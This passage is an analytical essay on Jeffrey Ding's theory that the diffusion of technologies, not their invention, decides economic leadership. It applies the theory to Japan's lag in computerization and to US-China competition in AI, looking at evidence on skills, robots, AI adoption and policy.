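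If Japanese companies had been badly short of programmers, they would probably have raised pay to compete for them. But Cole cites figures in which male software engineers in Japan earned 49–57% as much as their American counterparts, while Japanese male engineers in general earned 57–63% as much as theirs. Japanese firms were also reluctant to hire computer science graduates, and software work had a reputation for long hours, low pay and stress. Most of this evidence dates from after 2000, so conditions may have been different in the 1990s.

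Cole concludes that weak demand from companies may explain more of the American lead than a shortage of people in Japan does. In a later article, *The Japanese Software Industry* (2014), he and Yoshifumi Nakata blame the industry's structure and a failure to understand early on how valuable software could be. Japanese universities trained too few software specialists partly because employers did not ask for more. If Cole is right, expanding computer science departments in the 1980s would have helped less than Ding's account implies.

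### Management, company training and the military

Differences in management are a strong alternative explanation for the American lead. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Raffaella Sadun and John Van Reenen argued in 2012 that better management allowed American multinationals to get more productivity than their European rivals from the same IT spending. They and their co-authors also found that multinationals tend to take their management practices abroad. An American company's subsidiary in Europe hires mostly from the local workforce, so if it gets more out of its computers than local companies do, local training is unlikely to be the reason.

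Ding cites this work, but his chapter does not discuss management as a cause. The comparison was with European firms, so it does not directly show what happened in Japan. Management and training could also reinforce each other, since a manager who understands computers will hire more people who can use them. But the management explanation accounts for the fact that the American gains were largest in shops and warehouses, which counts of graduates do not explain. Neither Ding nor Arora and colleagues show that American retailers employed more computer scientists than Japanese ones.

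The argument that Japanese capitalism favoured small improvements over radical inventions comes from the "varieties of capitalism" school. Its account of training is close to Ding's. It distinguishes liberal economies such as the United States, where workers learn general skills, from coordinated ones such as Germany and Japan, where they learn skills specific to an industry. Peter Hall and David Soskice supported the argument with patents from only four years and two countries, the United States and Germany. Ding cites Japan's strong patent record in reply. He also objects that the theory treats all general skills alike, although Japan was improving its general schooling and fell short specifically in software engineering.

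These replies do not rule out that Japan's economic system shaped how it trained programmers. Long careers at one company give employers good reason to pay for training and students less reason to get a computing degree that other employers would recognize. The way Japanese firms employed people may therefore have contributed to the weakness of Japanese computer science.

The third rival explanation is military spending. The US Army paid for ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer, and the armed forces were the main supporters of computing research in the 1940s and 1950s. Ding replies that this support mattered mainly in the early years, again citing Japan's record. Decades after the US military helped develop the first computers and transistors, Japan dominated many of the industries that made them, so the early support had not secured a lasting US lead in production.

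This is a good answer to the claim that military orders for equipment kept the United States ahead, but a weaker one to the claim that military support for education did. Ding acknowledges in a footnote that DARPA helped build computer science as a discipline, so defence money paid for part of the skill infrastructure he credits with spreading computers. Military support and university training are therefore two stages of the same explanation.

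### What one case can support

A comparison of two countries cannot separate all these causes. In his 2024 book, Ding also statistically analyzes software engineering skills and computerization across a larger group of countries. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, who discuss the book in Drezner and colleagues, see this as a test of whether the theory applies beyond the great powers. A correlation between skills and computerization would make the link from training to computer use more credible, but it would not by itself show which came first, because countries that use more computers also need more people to program them. Wei and Solingen also want Ding to specify in advance which institutions make training effective, rather than infer their quality from how far the technology spread.

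Ding writes that the Japanese case gives his theory only "muted" support, because the theory explains how a country overtakes the leader and Japan never did. Yet in the same chapter he calls the gap in software engineering the crucial factor in America's success with computers. To support that stronger claim, he would need evidence that American shops, banks and other users adopted computers faster where they could hire more trained people.

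## Applying the lesson to the United States and China in AI

### Ding's forecast

In *U.S.-China competition in AI and the Fourth Industrial Revolution*, a chapter of his 2021 thesis, Ding expects AI to spread the way electricity and computers did, and the competition between the United States and China to last for decades as a result. Countries that led in earlier general-purpose technologies took at least four decades to get the productivity gains. Ding dates the current form of AI to the early 2010s, when deep learning (training large neural networks on data) took off. He therefore expects the adjustment to last until around the 2050s and thinks the main gains are unlikely to arrive before 2030.

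Others expected faster results. Graham Allison of Harvard and Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, warned in 2020 that China could overtake the United States in applying AI within a decade. The investor Kai-Fu Lee expected China's productivity gains to come in the 2020s. Ding still describes a "diffusion marathon" over decades in *China vs. USA* (2026), an interview from the *South China Morning Post*.

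The forecast depends heavily on the starting date. Four decades from the first popular chatbots in 2022 would end in the 2060s. But some economists Ding cites treat AI as the latest stage of programmable computing, which firms have been adjusting to for a long time. Ding also concedes that the wait may have become shorter with each new general-purpose technology.

His second prediction is that adoption will matter more than invention. No country can keep every advance in such a broad technology to itself, so he found China's contributions to AI research neither surprising nor particularly alarming. His third is that the United States will spread AI more successfully than China, because it has more people who can apply it and closer links between universities and companies. Ding thinks China's prospects depend more on people like Yuan Wenkai than on hires like Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google's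 deep learning team whose move to the Chinese company Baidu made headlines in 2014. Yuan, a former warehouse clerk from an ordinary vocational school, became an expert in automation and raised his warehouse's sorting capacity by 20,000 orders an hour.

Ding's policy advice follows from these predictions. In an interview with Wang (2025), *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, he recommends training AI engineers through community colleges and skill certificates. He also wants the government to fund technology centres and advisers who help small businesses adopt AI. In his reply to Drezner and colleagues, he argues that the United States should keep admitting Chinese students, who add to its supply of AI engineers, and that its policymakers worry too much about inventions leaking to China.

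The advice about leaks applies to economic growth. In his 2023 testimony to the US Senate's intelligence committee, *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding accepted that invention may deserve priority where the concern is military power or control of supply chains.

### The diffusion deficit

Ding told the senators that China had a "diffusion deficit", meaning that it was much better at inventing technology than at adopting it. He had developed the idea in a journal article, *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*. To measure the deficit, he took indicators from the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations ranking of countries, and sorted them into measures of innovation, such as the research spending of a country's top firms, and measures of diffusion, such as links between businesses and universities. He then averaged each country's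 world ranks within each group. The table shows these averages, where a lower number is better, alongside his other evidence.

| Indicator | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank on innovation, 2020 | 11.9 | 13.8 |
| Average rank on diffusion, 2020 | 26.9 | 47.2 |
| Rank in access to and use of information technology, 2017 | 16 | 83 |
| Firms using cloud computing, 2018 | Over 85% | Less than half the US rate |
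| Universities with at least one author of a leading AI conference paper, 2020–21 | 159 | 29 |

Some of the deficit comes from the choice of indicators. Several innovation measures count only a country's top three firms or universities, which favours large countries because they have more of both. The United States also ranks 15 places lower on diffusion than on innovation. China's drop of 33 places is much larger, but China is poorer than most of the countries ahead of it, and poorer countries tend to use most technologies less. If income is the main reason, the deficit should shrink as China grows richer.

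Ding also told the Senate that Chinese language models were years behind, not months. By November 2026, some estimates put the gap at three to six months, according to Green European Journal's *Beyond the Race* (2026). He was wrong about the gap, but the result is consistent with his theory, which holds that inventions spread quickly between advanced economies. The same article reports that China received 74.2% of the AI patents granted worldwide in 2024 and the United States 12.1%. The United States still has the most capable models, so patent counts are a poor guide even to innovation.

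### Robots

One of Ding's main examples of slow diffusion in China was robot density, the number of industrial robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. In 2018 the United States ranked eighth in the world and China 20th. China then seemed to rise quickly, and the International Federation of Robotics, an industry body, ranked it third for 2023, with a density of 470.

That figure was far too high because it left out many Chinese workers. In *China's Robot Density is Overstated*, the blogger ameliakmichael estimated the true density at 167 robots per 10,000 workers. The federation switched to new Chinese labour statistics in April 2026 and got almost the same result. Its release, *Robot Density Surges in Europe, Asia, and Americas* (2026), ranks China 22nd in 2024, with 166 robots per 10,000 workers, and the United States eighth, with 307.

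The two countries' ranks have therefore barely changed since 2018, but China is catching up. Its robot density rose by 17% in a year, compared with 4% in North America. If both rates continued, China would pass the United States in 2030. The International Federation of Robotics reports that Chinese factories installed 295,000 robots in 2024, 54% of the world total and almost twice as many as in 2018.

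However, robot density is a weak indicator of AI adoption. Industrial robots do not need AI, and Japan fell behind in using computers despite its early lead in robots.

### AI use by people and firms

By December 2025, 602 million people in China, or 42.8% of the population, had used generative AI in the previous six months, up from 249 million a year earlier. China Innovation Watch, a business newsletter, compares that percentage with a survey in which 54.6% of working-age Americans used generative AI, and concludes that China is behind.

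The comparison is unfair to China because the Chinese figure includes children and the elderly. China has roughly 970 million people aged 15 to 64. If nine in ten of its users are in that group, about 56% of working-age people there use generative AI, slightly more than in the United States.

The Wire China reports that China's top models have fewer regular users than the leading American ones. But American models have users all over the world, so their totals do not measure use within the United States. The totals for Chinese models also leave out people who download open models and run them on their own computers.

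Data on firms would be more useful for testing Ding's theory, but the available data are worse. *The AI Deflation of China's Tech Giants*, an issue of Ding's ChinAI newsletter, discusses a Chinese article that puts AI adoption among Chinese companies at no more than 15%, but Ding could not find a source for the number. The US Census Bureau found that 9.7% of American firms were using AI to produce goods or services in August 2025, while business surveys with broader questions give much higher figures. Without answers to the same question from both countries, we cannot tell which country's firms use AI more.

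### Training and government plans

Ding's count of 159 American and 29 Chinese universities is odd evidence for his theory. A university qualifies if it employs at least one researcher with one paper at a leading AI conference, so the count is a poor measure of how many ordinary engineers universities train. According to a footnote in his thesis chapter, however, China ranked second to the United States in total AI scientists and engineers in 2017, but only sixth in the most productive and highly cited ones. China was therefore closer to the United States in the broad supply of talent, which Ding considers decisive, than in top scientists and engineers.

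More recent developments also make the American advantage less secure. In autumn 2025, 62% of the North American computing departments that answered a Computing Research Association survey reported falling undergraduate enrolment. At about the same time, schools in Beijing began teaching at least eight hours of AI a year. That is too little to train an engineer, and the American pool of computing graduates is still growing even if fewer students join it each year. Fudan University in Shanghai reports that the net inflow of AI talent to the United States has dropped by about 89% since its peak in 2017. This may matter more than the changes in education, since immigrants accounted for most of the widening talent gap with Japan in the late 1990s.

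China's strategy has also changed. In 2021 Ding described it as an attempt to win leading sectors, citing a 2017 plan to "occupy the commanding heights" of AI. In August 2025 China's cabinet issued its "AI Plus" plan, which aims for more than 70% use of AI devices and agents by 2027 and 90% by 2030. In October the Communist Party's Central Committee called for more AI in industry, culture, public health and social governance. Hao Chen and Meg Rithmire of Harvard call this a "diffusion-forward" strategy in a paper that Chen discusses in the Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*.

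So Ding can no longer rely on China choosing the wrong goal. It is less clear whether the government can achieve the new goal, because firms can meet a target by buying AI without using it well.

### Who is ahead in adoption?

Observers disagree about how well China is doing. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics explains why China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many assume. He divides the competition into three races: for the most capable models, for adoption at home and for adoption abroad. He draws on "Shallow, Narrow, and Slow", Ding's analysis of how Chinese organizations adopted models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

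The economist Diana Choyleva is more impressed, arguing in *China is betting on spreading AI* (2026) that China is showing it can pursue the most advanced AI while deploying it widely. Chow (2026) reports in the *South China Morning Post* that Li Cheng of the University of Hong Kong and two co-authors go further. They give China a clear lead in AI applications and energy, and think China could end American dominance within 10 to 20 years. They credit cheap open models with speeding up adoption. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) also argues that open models make it cheaper to deploy AI in factories, logistics and robotics.

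Cheap models are only a limited advantage for China, though, because American firms can download them too, and price was not the main obstacle to adoption in Ding's historical cases, such as the electrification of factories. Chorzempa's caution seems better supported, since the available figures do not show that China leads in AI use among people or firms.

### Drezner on hindsight and politics

Daniel Drezner, a political scientist at Tufts University, objects that general-purpose technologies are easy to recognize only afterwards. If green technology turned out to be more widely useful than AI, a government that had followed Ding's advice might have built the wrong institutions. Ding admits in his thesis that if he had been writing in 2000, he might have chosen nanotechnology.

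Ding replies that researchers have found ways to identify such technologies early. The economist Sergio Petralia uses patents to score each technology on how fast its patenting grows, how many other kinds of technology use the same specialized vocabulary, and how often patents combine it with other technologies. In data from 2005–2010, before deep learning took off, image analysis ranked near the top. This is a success for the method, because image analysis was one of the first fields that deep learning transformed. But television ranked first and lighting also ranked above image analysis, so a government following Petralia's scores would not have known to bet on AI. In a separate article, Ding cites a study of job advertisements in which machine learning looked more like a general-purpose technology than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain did.

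The recognition problem has become less serious for AI now that about half of working-age Americans use it. Drezner's other objection is harder to answer. He thinks the theory lacks politics, because Ding does not explain why some governments build the right institutions and others do not. The gains also take so long to arrive that politicians have little reason to pay for them.

Ding agrees that this needs more research. He suggests that policies to spread a technology are hard to pass because their benefits are scattered across the economy, while support for a single industry has a few obvious winners. He thinks decentralized systems may handle this better because they respond faster to changing demand for skills. He points to the workforce programmes in the CHIPS and Science Act, the American law that subsidizes chip making, as proof that politicians can invest for the long term. But Congress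 attached those programmes to support for a leading sector, so they are weak evidence that it would fund diffusion for its own sake.

### Kang on China's size

Kang thought Japan was too small to catch up with the United States, but thinks China is large enough. With four times the American population, China needs only a quarter of American output per head to have an economy of the same size. Ding replies by repeating that efficiency matters as well as size, and adds that a larger population costs a government more in welfare and domestic security. He puts China's output at about 65% of the American total, below Japan's peak of 71%.

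Kang's arithmetic is correct, and by one measure China has already passed his threshold. According to Ding's thesis, Chinese output per head was about 30% of the American level in 2018, after adjusting for price differences. By that measure, China has had the larger economy since 2014. The 65% figure uses market exchange rates.

Kang also argues that China has unusual potential because productivity accounted for 78% of its growth in output per head between 1978 and 2007, but he leaves out the slowdown that followed. China's total factor productivity growth fell from 2.8% a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis to 0.7% in the decade after it. From 2000 to 2017, China's productivity level never exceeded 43% of the US level, whereas Japan's was already at 63% in 1960, three decades before its peak.

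China is therefore a long way from overtaking the United States in productivity, but it could become more powerful without doing so. In one OECD projection, China's output per head is half of America's in 2060, which would make its total economy much larger than America's even with a shrinking population.

### AI as a substitute for engineers

AI can now do some of the work that engineers do in Ding's theory. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen ask whether AI, unlike earlier technologies, replaces workers so quickly that it could drive its own diffusion. If a bank can get good software without hiring programmers, a country with many programmers loses much of its advantage. China could gain more from this than the United States if its skills shortage is larger.

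Evidence from software development suggests this has only partly happened. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity* (2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, check it, make it work with existing systems and persuade people to use it.

AI may take over more of these steps. Software releases are also an incomplete measure, because Ding's theory is mainly about the shops, banks and factories that use software. A retailer that asks an AI system to automate its stock orders may never release any software. For such firms, the scarce skill may become knowing the business well enough to reorganize it around AI. Diffusion would then matter as much as before, but the case for training engineers would be weaker and the case for good management stronger.

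### AI that speeds up AI research

If AI speeds up AI research, rivals may no longer be able to copy inventions as quickly as Ding assumes. The leading laboratory could use each new model to build a better one, pulling further ahead each time. A small early lead would then become decisive, much as in leading-sector theory.

In October 2026, Google DeepMind reported that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, even though AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). In November, DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build its successors, a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to *The News International*.

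Both can be true if progress would have slowed without AI's help, but neither is evidence that a small early lead is growing into a decisive one.

Even a real speed-up would help the United States only if China could not keep pace, and Chinese laboratories have been closing the gap. The benefits of better models would also have to spread to the rest of the economy. That could happen quickly if AI became good enough to redesign a firm's work as well as write its software. The country with the best models might then gain the economic lead without a large supply of trained engineers.
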